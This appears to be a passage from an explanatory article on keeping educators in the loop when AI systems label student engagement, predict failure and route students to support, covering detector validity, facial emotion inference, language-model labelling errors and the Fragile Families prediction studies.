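# Keeping educators in AI decisions about student motivation, engagement and access to support

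## What does it mean to keep an educator in the loop?

Many schools and universities use software that estimates how engaged a student is, or how likely the student is to fail or leave. Some of it also recommends or initiates support, such as tutoring, counselling, special education or money. Keeping an educator in the loop means requiring an educator to make or approve each decision before it takes effect. Here, an educator is a teacher, counsellor, adviser or support specialist trained for that decision. One student's case involves many decisions, and an educator may control some of them but not the most important ones.

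### From a missed login to an offer of help

Nora, an imaginary sixteen-year-old, used to open her school's learning platform most evenings and now opens it twice a week. Over half a term her attendance has slipped from 95 to 84 per cent, because her mother has moved to an early shift and Nora takes her younger brother to his school before going to her own. No school database records the reason. She still does most of the homework on paper, using a classmate's photographs of the tasks.

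Nora's school uses an engagement detector, a model that infers a student's attention, effort or emotion from logs, text, video or sensors. This one uses logs, and it labels Nora "low engagement". The label goes into an early warning system, which estimates which students are likely to fail, drop out or withdraw, and alerts staff. The system gives Nora a risk score of 0.34, its estimated probability that she will fail the year (some systems give a rank instead). It flags any student whose score is above the school's threshold of 0.30, so it alerts Nora's head of year.

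| Stage | What happens to Nora | What a person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The platform logs her sessions and staff mark the register | School leaders and vendors choose what to record and what to leave out |
| Label | Few logins become "low engagement" | Designers choose the cut-off; a teacher could check the label before it enters her record |
| Risk score | The model returns 0.34 | Designers choose which outcome to predict and which past students the model learns from |
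| Alert | 0.34 exceeds 0.30 | School leaders set the threshold and choose who receives alerts |
| Review | The head of year opens the alert | The head of year judges whether it fits, and whether to talk to Nora or phone home |
| Offer | Tutoring, counselling or nothing | An educator chooses the help; whoever runs the service finds a place |
| Take-up | An invitation arrives at home | Nora and her mother accept or decline |

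Most of the choices in the right-hand column are made before anyone mentions Nora. *Closing the loop* (Ninaus and Sailer, 2022) makes the same point about AI in education generally. It describes a cycle of data recording, pattern detection and adaptation, in which people choose the sensors, metrics and algorithm long before a teacher sees a result. The cycle closes because the student's response becomes new data. If Nora's tutoring runs through the learning platform, her logins will rise and her score may fall, whether or not her mornings get easier.

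The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flagged student who would not have had the predicted problem. Nora may well be one, since she could pass the year without help, though she could use some. A missed student has the problem but gets no flag, like a classmate who logs in every night, copies the answers and scores 0.12. A head of year who checks every alert carefully can catch the false alarms but will get no alert for the classmate. Ninaus and Sailer argue that the two kinds of error can have very different consequences, and that people should therefore decide case by case how much decision-making power to give a system. In their example, an online course wrongly classes a learner as not having understood a chapter and repeats it, and the learner loses trust or the will to continue.

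### Motivation, engagement and access to support

Motivation is what moves a student to start a piece of work, put effort into it and keep at it. It is a construct, which means people have to infer it because they can't observe it directly. A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for a construct, as logins do for engagement.

Engagement is a student's involvement in learning, and educational psychologists usually divide it into three kinds. Behavioural engagement is what a student does, such as attending, handing in work and joining discussions. Emotional engagement is how the student feels about the work and the school, including interest, boredom, anxiety and a sense of belonging. Cognitive engagement is the thinking a student puts in, for instance when planning an essay or working through a hard idea when memorising the answer would be enough. One kind can change without the others.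 Nora's recorded behaviour has dropped, but she may be thinking about the work as much as before, and a reader can't tell from the words "low engagement" which kind the software detected. Motivation can differ from all three, since a student may badly want to learn but have no time, or may turn up every day without caring.

Access to support means a student who needs help can get it in a form she can use. Someone has to notice that she needs help and offer it, she has to qualify under the rules, and there has to be a free place at a time she can attend. Tutoring at eight in the morning would give Nora no access, though it would appear as support in the school's figures.

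Some of these decisions are consequential, meaning that they change what a student is taught, offered, denied or recorded as, and are hard to undo. A special education placement, the loss of a grant and a label that follows a student to the next school are all consequential, but a reminder email hardly is.

Many schools organise help in tiers, and private schools in the United Arab Emirates have added AI to a model of this kind. *UAE private schools*, published by Emirates 24/7, describes the model using the schools' own account and the Ministry's letters to families. The first tier is evidence-based classroom teaching for all students, with continuous monitoring. Students who do not respond to it receive additional instruction in the second tier. The third tier is intensive, individual support and may involve outside specialists. The tiers rank the help rather than the students, and the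 head of one Abu Dhabi school told the outlet that staff use the data to plan support, not to fix students in categories.

The software analyses an "Academic Difficulties" indicator. The factors behind it include achievement, behaviour, language difficulties, additional educational needs, referrals, parental involvement and circumstances affecting the student or the family. The last factor could explain Nora's case, provided somebody had told the school. Schools ask families to share such observations, and an educational consultant quoted in the piece called AI a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it. This account comes from people who run or advise such programmes, and it includes no results. Emirates 24/7 also did not report two details that matter for keeping an educator in the loop: who decides that a student has failed to respond and must change tier, and what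 happens when a teacher disagrees with the analysis.

### In, on and over the loop

That gap is why we need stricter terms. With a human in the loop, Nora's invitation to tutoring waits until her head of year approves it. With a human on the loop, the system sends the invitation without waiting for approval, while the head of year monitors a dashboard and can step in to cancel it. "Human over the loop" is used more loosely, and some frameworks apply it to live supervision too. In its most useful sense, people govern the system without handling individual cases. They set its purpose, the data it may use and the threshold, and they review the results every term or so.

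The first two arrangements differ when nobody acts. If the head of year is off sick for a fortnight, Nora still gets her invitation when the educator is on the loop, but she hears nothing when the educator is in the loop, because nobody has approved it. Requiring approval is therefore not automatically kinder or safer. It protects a student against a bad label or a wrongful refusal, but it can also delay an offer of help that would have harmed no one.

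A second distinction concerns what the software does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, but they fit this case well. "0.34" is a prediction. "Offer tutoring" is a recommendation, and the two together make up advice. The decision is settling that Nora will get the offer, and execution is the booking, the letter and the entry in her file.

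Few people would object to software carrying out an educator's decision, such as by sending an automatic letter. It is more troubling when an educator merely carries out what the software has in effect decided. For example, a counsellor with time for twenty students might work down a ranked list of two hundred. She formally decides each case she takes up, but the ranking determines which cases she reaches. To really make the decision, an educator needs the authority to override the system's output, and the time and information to do so.

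### The 2023 recommendation

The U.S. Department of Education made "Emphasize Humans in the Loop" the first of seven recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023). It wrote that people should take part in noticing patterns and giving them meaning, and that teachers should stay in charge of major instructional decisions. The Department had held four listening sessions in the summer of 2022, with more than 700 attendees, where the main subject was keeping people at the centre. The sessions are good evidence of what people in education want, but they can't show whether a teacher's review improves what happens to students.

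The Department also gave a reason: "AI does not have the broad qualities of contextual judgment that people do." It gave the example of three pupils who make the same mathematical error. One has an Individualized Education Program, the plan that American schools draw up for a student with a disability, for a vision problem, another misunderstands the concept, and the third has just had a frustrating encounter on the playground. A teacher who knows this will not respond to all three in the same way, but the Department argued that AI systems often lack the data and judgement to consider such context. It mentioned adaptive classroom products that look only at a student's last three mathematics problems, without considering whether the student has such a plan.

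The example combines two separate shortcomings, limited data and limited judgement. A school could give the system the vision plan, which is already on file. Software that analyses the pupil's working as well as the answer might well identify the misconception. But the playground quarrel isn't recorded, and to record it a school would have to start monitoring the playground. Even with all three facts, someone still has to judge whether to enlarge the print, teach the idea again or give a child ten minutes to calm down. More data would fix the first shortcoming but perhaps not the second. The Department was writing in the first months of public chatbots, and models have changed enough since then that its claim about judgement needs retesting on current systems.

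The Department wanted AI in schools to resemble an electric bike, whose rider stays aware and in control while the motor multiplies their effort. It contrasted this with a robot vacuum, which does its job without its owner's involvement or oversight. The bike comparison suits a tool that a teacher steers from minute to minute, such as a lesson planner. An early warning system is much like the vacuum, since it runs over every student's records while nobody watches and staff see only what it turns up.

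In a handout summarising its report *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, the U.S. Department of Education asked for people in the loop "whenever AI is applied", but the report itself was less definite about how much a person should approve. Drawing on the education researcher Inge Molenaar, it described several degrees of delegation. The technology may only inform and recommend, or a teacher may hand over a specific task, such as feedback on one assignment. A teacher may also delegate broadly, with clear protocols for alerts, monitoring and taking back control. On the strict definition, this last arrangement is a human on the loop rather than in it. The Department advised great care over highly consequential decisions, such as course placement and disciplinary referral.

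The Department also recognised some of the difficulties. Review can add to a teacher's workload, and people tend towards automation bias, accepting a system's output without weighing the evidence against it. The Department cited research in which people followed a robot's directions in a simulated fire even after hearing that the robot was broken. Critics of the recommendation have stressed both problems.

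The U.S. Department of Education stated in the report's opening pages that the contents lack the force of law, apart from any statutory and regulatory requirements they include. In March 2025 the Trump administration abolished the Office of Educational Technology, which had produced the report. The trade outlet K-12 Dive reported that online access to the office's publications also ended, although the European Edtech Alliance keeps an archive.

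Federal policy kept some of this idea. One principle in the U.S. Department of Education's July 2025 AI guidance was that educators should lead AI projects in schools, according to K-12 Dive. In April 2026, the Department's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) set a priority for grants on AI in education. *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* (Bailey, 2026) points out that the Secretary can attach this priority to existing grant competitions, but that it is neither a regulation nor a mandate. On 3 December 2026, the Department rescinded 118 guidance documents that it called outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary, according to *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026). *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that they included the Biden administration's guidance on AI bias, a separate document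 from the 2023 report. The 2023 report had no legal force, whether or not the Department also rescinded it, so its value depends on its arguments. Any binding duties of oversight come from elsewhere.

### Three questions

The argument depends on facts that the Department mostly assumed, including how well the system's data measure motivation and engagement. Logins, attendance, text or video may track these well, badly, or well for some students and badly for others. It is also unclear how much of a life like Nora's any set of variables can capture.

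Involving an educator could make the decision more or less fair. The head of year may know about the early shift. Or they may have two hundred students, ten minutes and a settled opinion that Nora is lazy, in which case the model's 0.34 could be fairer than their judgement.

Even an educator who understands Nora perfectly may change nothing, because the tutor has no free hour or the review comes after the exams. So the last question is whether students do better when a person reviews their cases than they would if the system had acted alone or nobody had acted.

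## What do AI systems measure when they report motivation or engagement?

An engagement detector measures traces such as clicks, answers, typed words or facial movements. Someone then has to match those traces to a label like "engaged", and the label can be wrong even when every trace is correct. For example, Nora's login count was accurate, but the label "low engagement" may have been wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, define a measurement model as a statistical model that links a construct, such as engagement, to things people can observe. Every such model rests on assumptions. A crude one would be that engagement equals the number of logins, which few people would defend if they saw it written down. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way designers measured it. This mismatch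 is hard to notice when people use the same word for the construct and its measure.

### How designers build a detector

Suppose a company wants its mathematics platform to detect boredom. Its designers first choose the construct to measure, in this case an emotion. The detectors described below learn from labels for behaviour, emotion or thinking. A product that turns their output into a "motivation score" adds an inference that needs its own evidence.

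The designers next need labels, which are the answers the model learns from. They can ask students how they feel, perhaps with a question on the screen every ten minutes. They can also send trained observers into classrooms to code what each student is doing and seems to be feeling, or pay people to code recordings afterwards. Students have access to their own feelings, but they may not want to admit boredom, and some have trouble putting a feeling into words. Observers don't depend on a student's candour, but they have to infer boredom from behaviour, such as staring out of the window.

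The designers then turn raw data into features, such as the seconds between two answers or the number of hints per problem. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. To validate the model, the designers test it on students whose data was not used in training. If one student's records appear in both the training and test data, the model can score well by relying on patterns specific to that student. Finally, someone sets the threshold above which the teacher's screen shows "bored".

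Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model matches the label, and it can be high even when a detector misses much of the rare behaviour it is meant to find. Suppose a human coder marks 10 of 100 clips as guessing. The detector also marks 10, but the coder marked only five of those. The two agree on 90 clips (five that both marked and 85 that neither did), so accuracy is 90 per cent even though the detector missed half the guessing.

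Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters had marked clips at random, each at their actual rate. Here pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

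### Log-based detectors

Logs take little extra effort to obtain because the platform collects them anyway. Researchers have often used them to look for "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software's design to get answers without doing the work. A student might ask for hints until the software reveals the solution, or try every number from one to ten.

People supply the labels here too. For *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two researchers cut logs into clips of eight actions, agreed on patterns that indicate gaming, and coded 100 clips separately, with high agreement (kappa = 0.86). They found gaming in 33 per cent of all their clips, whereas many earlier studies found it in 3 to 10 per cent. Tutoring systems of similar design, with rule-based steps and hints, typically produce rates of 20 to 40 per cent. So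 the amount of gaming depends heavily on the software, and a school that changed platforms could see the rate triple with the same students.

Models have had more trouble reproducing such codes. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes two earlier attempts using logs from Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a tutoring program. In one, an expert explained aloud how they judged sequences of five actions, and researchers turned the explanations into 13 patterns. The resulting model reached a kappa of 0.43 on the data used to build it and 0.33 on unseen data.

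A machine-learning model of the same behaviour reached 0.22 on unseen data. Its AUC was 0.69, so it would rank a random gaming sequence above a random non-gaming one about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. These detectors are old, so their results are a baseline rather than a limit. The coders' 0.86 also comes from a different platform, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.22 doesn't cleanly measure what is lost by automating the coding.

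Logs record gaming fairly directly, because the clicks are the behaviour. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) cites evidence that students who game show little or no improvement over time, even as they progress through the software. Inferring motivation from gaming is less reliable. A student who clicks through every hint may not care, but she may also be panicking about a deadline or want a worked example that the platform doesn't offer.

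Other log-based models use the word engagement for their inputs. Rodríguez-Ortiz, Santana-Mancilla and Anido-Rifón (2026), in *Beyond Grades*, trained a model on 4,230 student-course records from a Mexican university, using 26 features from its learning and assessment platforms. The model predicted five indicators, including missing assignments, procrastination and exam performance, and accounted for 98 per cent of their variation. "Engagement variables" were among the most influential features. The 98 per cent figure measures how well the model predicted the five indicators and would be the same whatever those features were called, so a school can't use it to judge whether they measure engagement.

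A school that buys a detector also needs to know whether it works on students unlike those in the training data. In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) tested detectors of affect (emotions such as boredom and frustration) on urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups transferred better than those trained on one, but still didn't generalise fully across the groups. Detectors transferred better between urban and suburban students than to or from rural students.

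Five years later, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) got a more encouraging result from a much larger sample. They used a year of log data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform and grouped the students by demographics and by how they typically used the platform. A model trained on one group did about as well on the others, and separate models for each group did only slightly better.

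The second study's size is a strength, but the two studies grouped students differently, and neither shows how a model would perform with a new school's students. Both also test a model by comparing its output with labels, so they can't detect bias in the labels themselves. If observers tend to read quiet students from one community as bored, a model can reproduce those labels accurately in every group and still pass.

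### Faces, gaze and sensors

Some detectors use a webcam, and others use voice recordings, eye trackers or wristbands. DAiSEE, a public set of 9,068 clips of about ten seconds each from 112 people learning online, has become a common benchmark for webcam detectors. *ViBED-Net* (2025), which uses both the face and the surrounding scene, relies on it. DAiSEE has about 80 clips per person, so a careless split between training and test data would leave the same faces in both.

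*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) reports that ten annotators voted on the labels for each DAiSEE clip. The labels cover boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, with engagement running from very low to very high. A model that scores well on DAiSEE therefore reproduces the pooled impression of people who watched ten seconds of video. Pooling ten votes dilutes one annotator's odd reading but doesn't correct a misreading they all share, such as taking a frown of concentration for annoyance.

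Software that infers emotion from a face must first detect movements, such as a lowered brow, and then interpret them. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on both steps in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. In ideal laboratory images, automated coding of movements matched expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time. In a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Computer vision has improved a good deal since then, and detecting facial movements may well be a solvable problem.

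The second job, inferring emotion from a facial expression, is harder because people often feel an emotion without showing the expected expression. Barrett and colleagues examined how often the expected expression accompanies anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They drew on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and its intensity correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. Most studies didn't report how often the same expression appears without the emotion.

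A field study of judo winners suggests that facial expressions depend on more than emotion. Only 25 of 119 winners produced the kind of smile that psychologists have treated as a sign of real happiness. Whether fighters were interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy they reported feeling.

That missing false-positive rate matters in a classroom. Suppose that boredom, which isn't one of the six emotions, behaves like them, that 20 of 100 students are bored, and that 22 per cent of the bored students show a "bored" face. A camera system would detect four or five of them and miss the rest. If 5 per cent of the other 80 students made the same face, it would also flag four who aren't bored. If 15 per cent did, it would flag twelve who aren't bored, and most of its flags would be wrong.

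Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Eye trackers have a similar limit, since a student can look steadily at a paragraph while thinking about something else.

Researchers disagree about how reliably facial expressions indicate emotion. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that emotions occurred together with their full predicted expressions at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions they studied do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule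 and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that the same data show a substantial association, larger than 76 per cent of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is big enough to interest a psychologist who compares group averages. But its square is 0.09, which means that one variable accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other, so a teacher can learn very little from it about one student on a particular day.

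Other studies offer mixed evidence on how reliably faces show emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), even actors used different facial expressions for the same emotion, and they portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces. But *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which analyzed 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan, identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between reported emotional experiences. So faces do carry information, probably more than the six textbook expressions suggest. A richer model may extract more of it, but would still have to be shown to work for individual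 students doing schoolwork. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion inference in education, so the question is partly moot there.

### Language models that process chat and writing

The messages a student writes to an AI tutor can show thinking in a way that clicks can't. Researchers often classify these messages using ICAP, a framework that divides cognitive engagement into passive, active, constructive and interactive. According to ICAP, learning deepens as engagement moves from passive to interactive.

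*From Dialogue to Task* (2026) adapted ICAP to students' conversations with generative AI. A message counts as active if the student takes up specific academic content without explaining their thinking, and as constructive if it contains the student's own reasoning. An exchange is interactive if the student and the AI develop an idea together over several turns. People and a language model shared the coding, and people checked the results. Agreement ranged from 85.5 to 97.5 per cent across categories, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.83.

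Those figures are good, and much better than the old gaming detectors' results, though the task was different. They apply only to what students wrote. If a student reads the AI's explanation, works through it on paper and types "ok thanks", the coder puts them in the lowest category because the message contains no concept, attempt or reasoning.

Reliable coding also depends on having people in the process. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested how current models label students without human help. The models labelled why a pupil got a maths question wrong, not how engaged the pupil was, but both tasks involve inferring an unseen state of mind from words. The transcripts came from live online tutoring by Third Space Learning, which works with schools in Britain and the United States.

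Two researchers independently labelled 100 excerpts. They chose among five explanations, including uncertainty, a procedural slip and a conceptual gap, or recorded that the excerpt didn't support a diagnosis. Their agreement was only 0.59 (kappa), and they settled 29 disagreements by checking the transcript and the codebook. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then labelled the same excerpts.

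| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One researcher with the other, before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model with the researchers' agreed labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| The models' majority vote with the agreed labels | 0.57 |
| One model with another | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The models agreed with one another far more than with the researchers, because they made the same mistakes. Their most common wrong answer was "conceptual gap". The researchers judged that 21 of the 100 excerpts held too little information for any diagnosis, but each model reached that conclusion for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the recording cut out while a pupil was halfway through a correct division, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The researchers also ran a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at its maximum reasoning setting, and it did no better, scoring 0.59.

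Some excerpts were probably ambiguous, since even two researchers who knew the codebook reached agreement of only 0.59. The models also had only a transcript, without the pupil's tone of voice or written work. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that were hard to tell apart. But ambiguity alone would scatter the models' errors, and these leaned one way. A tutor whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed worried about errors in this direction. A pupil who keeps getting corrected for misunderstandings she doesn't have may start to believe she is bad at maths, so a faulty label could damage the motivation a school hoped to protect.

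On this evidence, agreement among three independent models is little reason to trust their labels until people have checked them, though a vendor might reasonably see the models as a strong check on each other. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to raise the same concern about the wider use of language models as judges.

### Why matching the labels isn't enough

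Testing a model on students who weren't in its training data shows how well it predicts their labels. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from validity, which is whether the measurements mean what people take them to mean. They treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into several checks, most of which a school could run on Nora's "low engagement" label.

| Check | Applied to "low engagement" |
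|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability: does the measure stay stable when the construct does? | Compare a student's labels in two ordinary weeks |
| Content validity: does it cover the construct, and only that? | List what it omits, such as homework on paper |
| Convergent validity: does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare it with students' own reports and with classroom observation |
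| Discriminant validity: does it pick up something else? | See whether it follows home internet access more closely than effort |
| Predictive validity: does it predict related things outside the model? | See whether it predicts participation in lessons away from the platform |
| Consequences: what happens when people use it? | Follow what the school does with students who get the label |

Some measures fail the simplest of these checks. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that used students' test scores to rate a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though nobody's teaching changes that much in a year.

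Convergent validity is hard to establish for engagement because the other measures are questionable too. A student may report that she was absorbed while an observer codes her as daydreaming, and no third instrument can settle who was right. Barrett and colleagues make this point about emotion research in general. Every measure of an emotional state depends on somebody's judgement at some stage, so what researchers call accuracy is often agreement between judgements. Very poor agreement is a good reason to distrust a label, but people can also agree closely because they have all made the same wrong inference.

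Discriminant validity deserves the most attention in schools. The best-known failure comes from American health care, where some hospital systems tried to find the patients with the greatest needs by using a model that predicted the cost of their care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black. Logins have the same weakness as costs, since they depend on access as well as on need or interest.

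For a month, the platform records the same activity for three of Nora's classmates: two twelve-minute sessions a week, every assigned problem right on the first attempt, no hints, and no optional problems. Amir is bored. He can do the work but sees no point in it, and he stops as soon as he is allowed to. Leila mastered the topic last year and spends her evenings on harder problems from a library book. Tomas would happily do the optional problems, but he shares a laptop with two sisters and has to hand it over.

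A detector that receives only these logs must return the same output for all three students. If it returns "low engagement", it is right about Amir but wrong about Leila and Tomas. If it returns "engaged", it is wrong about Amir. It could instead return a 0.6 probability of boredom, because observers had judged 60 per cent of earlier students with this record to be bored. That figure might be accurate for the group, but a teacher still couldn't tell which of the three is bored. A larger model wouldn't help, because nothing in the logs distinguishes them.

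A longer record wouldn't correct the error either. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of measuring someone's height many times. If the errors fall evenly above and below the true height, they average out to nearly zero, and the average measurement approaches the true height. The errors in Tomas's record all fall on one side, because each evening on the shared laptop makes him look less interested than he is. After a year of logs, the school would be more confident in the wrong answer.

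The three also need different things. Amir needs work he can see a reason for, Leila needs harder problems, and Tomas needs a laptop. An automatic reminder to log in more often would go to all three without helping any of them.

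## Can a student's context be reduced to measured variables?

Tomas's school could solve part of its problem by adding a database field for students who share a computer, which would give the detector a way to tell him apart from Amir. Leila's library book would need another field, and the early shift Nora's mother works would need a third. It is harder to say whether enough fields could ever capture a student's context, meaning the circumstances, relationships and history that explain what the student does.

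People who say measured variables would never fully capture a student's context are usually making several arguments at once. At least five are worth separating, because evidence can refute one without affecting another.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A good decision about a student depends on certain facts, and the school's data omit many of them | Decisions based on the data alone will often be wrong |
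| Different meanings | The same behaviour means different things in different cultures and families, and the data record only the behaviour | The data can't settle what the behaviour means |
| Group and individual | A risk score describes students with similar records, and such students turn out differently | The score can't settle what is true of this student |
| Measurement effects | Students and staff react to a measure, and their reactions change what it records | A measure becomes less trustworthy once a school acts on it |
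| A duty to answer | A school owes a student a response from someone who knows her and can answer for the decision, and software can't answer for anything | A person must make consequential decisions, however accurate the software is |

### Facts that never reach the record

In September 2026, the South African outlet TimesLIVE reported remarks by Willem Kitshoff, who runs an education technology company. He said AI could detect when a student's attendance and marks fall together, which teachers of large classes may not have time to notice. But he also said, "AI can see something has changed. It cannot see why." He said the family might have no food or no way to get the child to school, someone at home might be ill, a parent might have just lost a job, or other pupils might be bullying the child. Kitshoff sells technology to schools, so he had little to gain by stressing its limits.

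A school could record some of these facts, for instance by asking about transport on a form, but a bullied pupil may tell nobody. So the argument has a weak version, that schools haven't collected the relevant facts, and a strong version, that they couldn't collect enough of them. To test the strong version, we need a dataset built by people who set out to record everything that matters in a child's life.

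The Fragile Families study comes close to reducing a student's context to measured variables. It has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave entrants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken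 job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning.

The organisers scored each entry with R², which compares a model's squared error with the squared error from guessing the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average guess scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small gain, because cutting the squared error by 20 per cent reduces the typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, by only about 11 per cent.

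The organisers also built a simple baseline from four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured at age nine. The best entries did only somewhat better than this baseline, and many did worse.

The errors depended much more on the family than on the method. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and children with unusually high or low grades tended to be the hardest to predict. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for families that had experienced the event. This would discourage schools, which buy early warning systems to find the unusual cases.

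R² is a harsh measure for rare events such as eviction, which only 6 per cent of families in the training data had experienced. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, also points out that the Challenge's scores are hard to compare across its yes-or-no outcomes. The result for grades, which matters most here, has neither problem.

### Why the predictions missed

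Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organisers, told Princeton's public affairs school that there were two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for an answer. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. Each family's main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

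They split prediction error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a student's grade average, X is everything in the student's record, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among students with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those students.

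Suppose ten students have identical records, and five of them end up with a grade average of 3.5 and five with 2.5. The true average for the group is 3.0, so a model that predicts 2.8 for all ten has a learning error of 0.04 and an irreducible error of 0.25. A better algorithm could remove the 0.04 by predicting 3.0, but it would still miss every student by half a grade point. Only a new variable that separates the two groups could reduce the 0.25.

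The interviews suggested that some irreducible error comes from important events that happen after researchers have measured the variables. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She began to struggle in class and eventually dropped out. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother ordered him back upstairs.

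In other cases the relevant fact existed early enough to be recorded, but the survey didn't capture it. Lola did much better than the model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother couldn't be relied on. A variable can also be too coarse. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That grouped her with children whose mothers were merely distant, though she and her mother fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

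Asking about neighbours might not have improved the study's predictions much. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved them. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. That may have mattered a lot to him, but asking about it would be useless for almost everyone else.

Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can also increase learning error, because the data then contain fewer close matches for each student. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Adding more students to the data reduces learning error but does not change irreducible error.

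These explanations need some caution, because an interviewer who talks to a family for long enough can probably find a story to fit any grade. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the outcomes. A teacher who knew Bella at nine would not have predicted her father's death either. The teacher's advantage comes later, when someone at school can hear about the death the week it happens and respond.

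A school's early warning system also has an easier task than the Challenge did. It may predict this year's results from last term's marks, and Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the gap is very short or when past values of an outcome predict future ones well. A score of 0.2 over six years is therefore weak evidence of how accurate this term's alerts are, but it should make a school sceptical of any product that claims to forecast a nine-year-old's future.

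### More data and newer methods

One strong objection to leaving these decisions to educators is that a model can use more of a student's record than a busy teacher. Nora's head of year may only have time to look at her attendance and latest marks, while software can go through every register and assignment since she joined the school, and do the same for all her classmates overnight.

The objection is right about coverage, but using more of each record may add little. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the Fragile Families data to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the best procedure beat a single-variable model by only 0.01. The outcomes they predicted well were mostly physical, such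 as height and weight, along with a few family circumstances such as household income.

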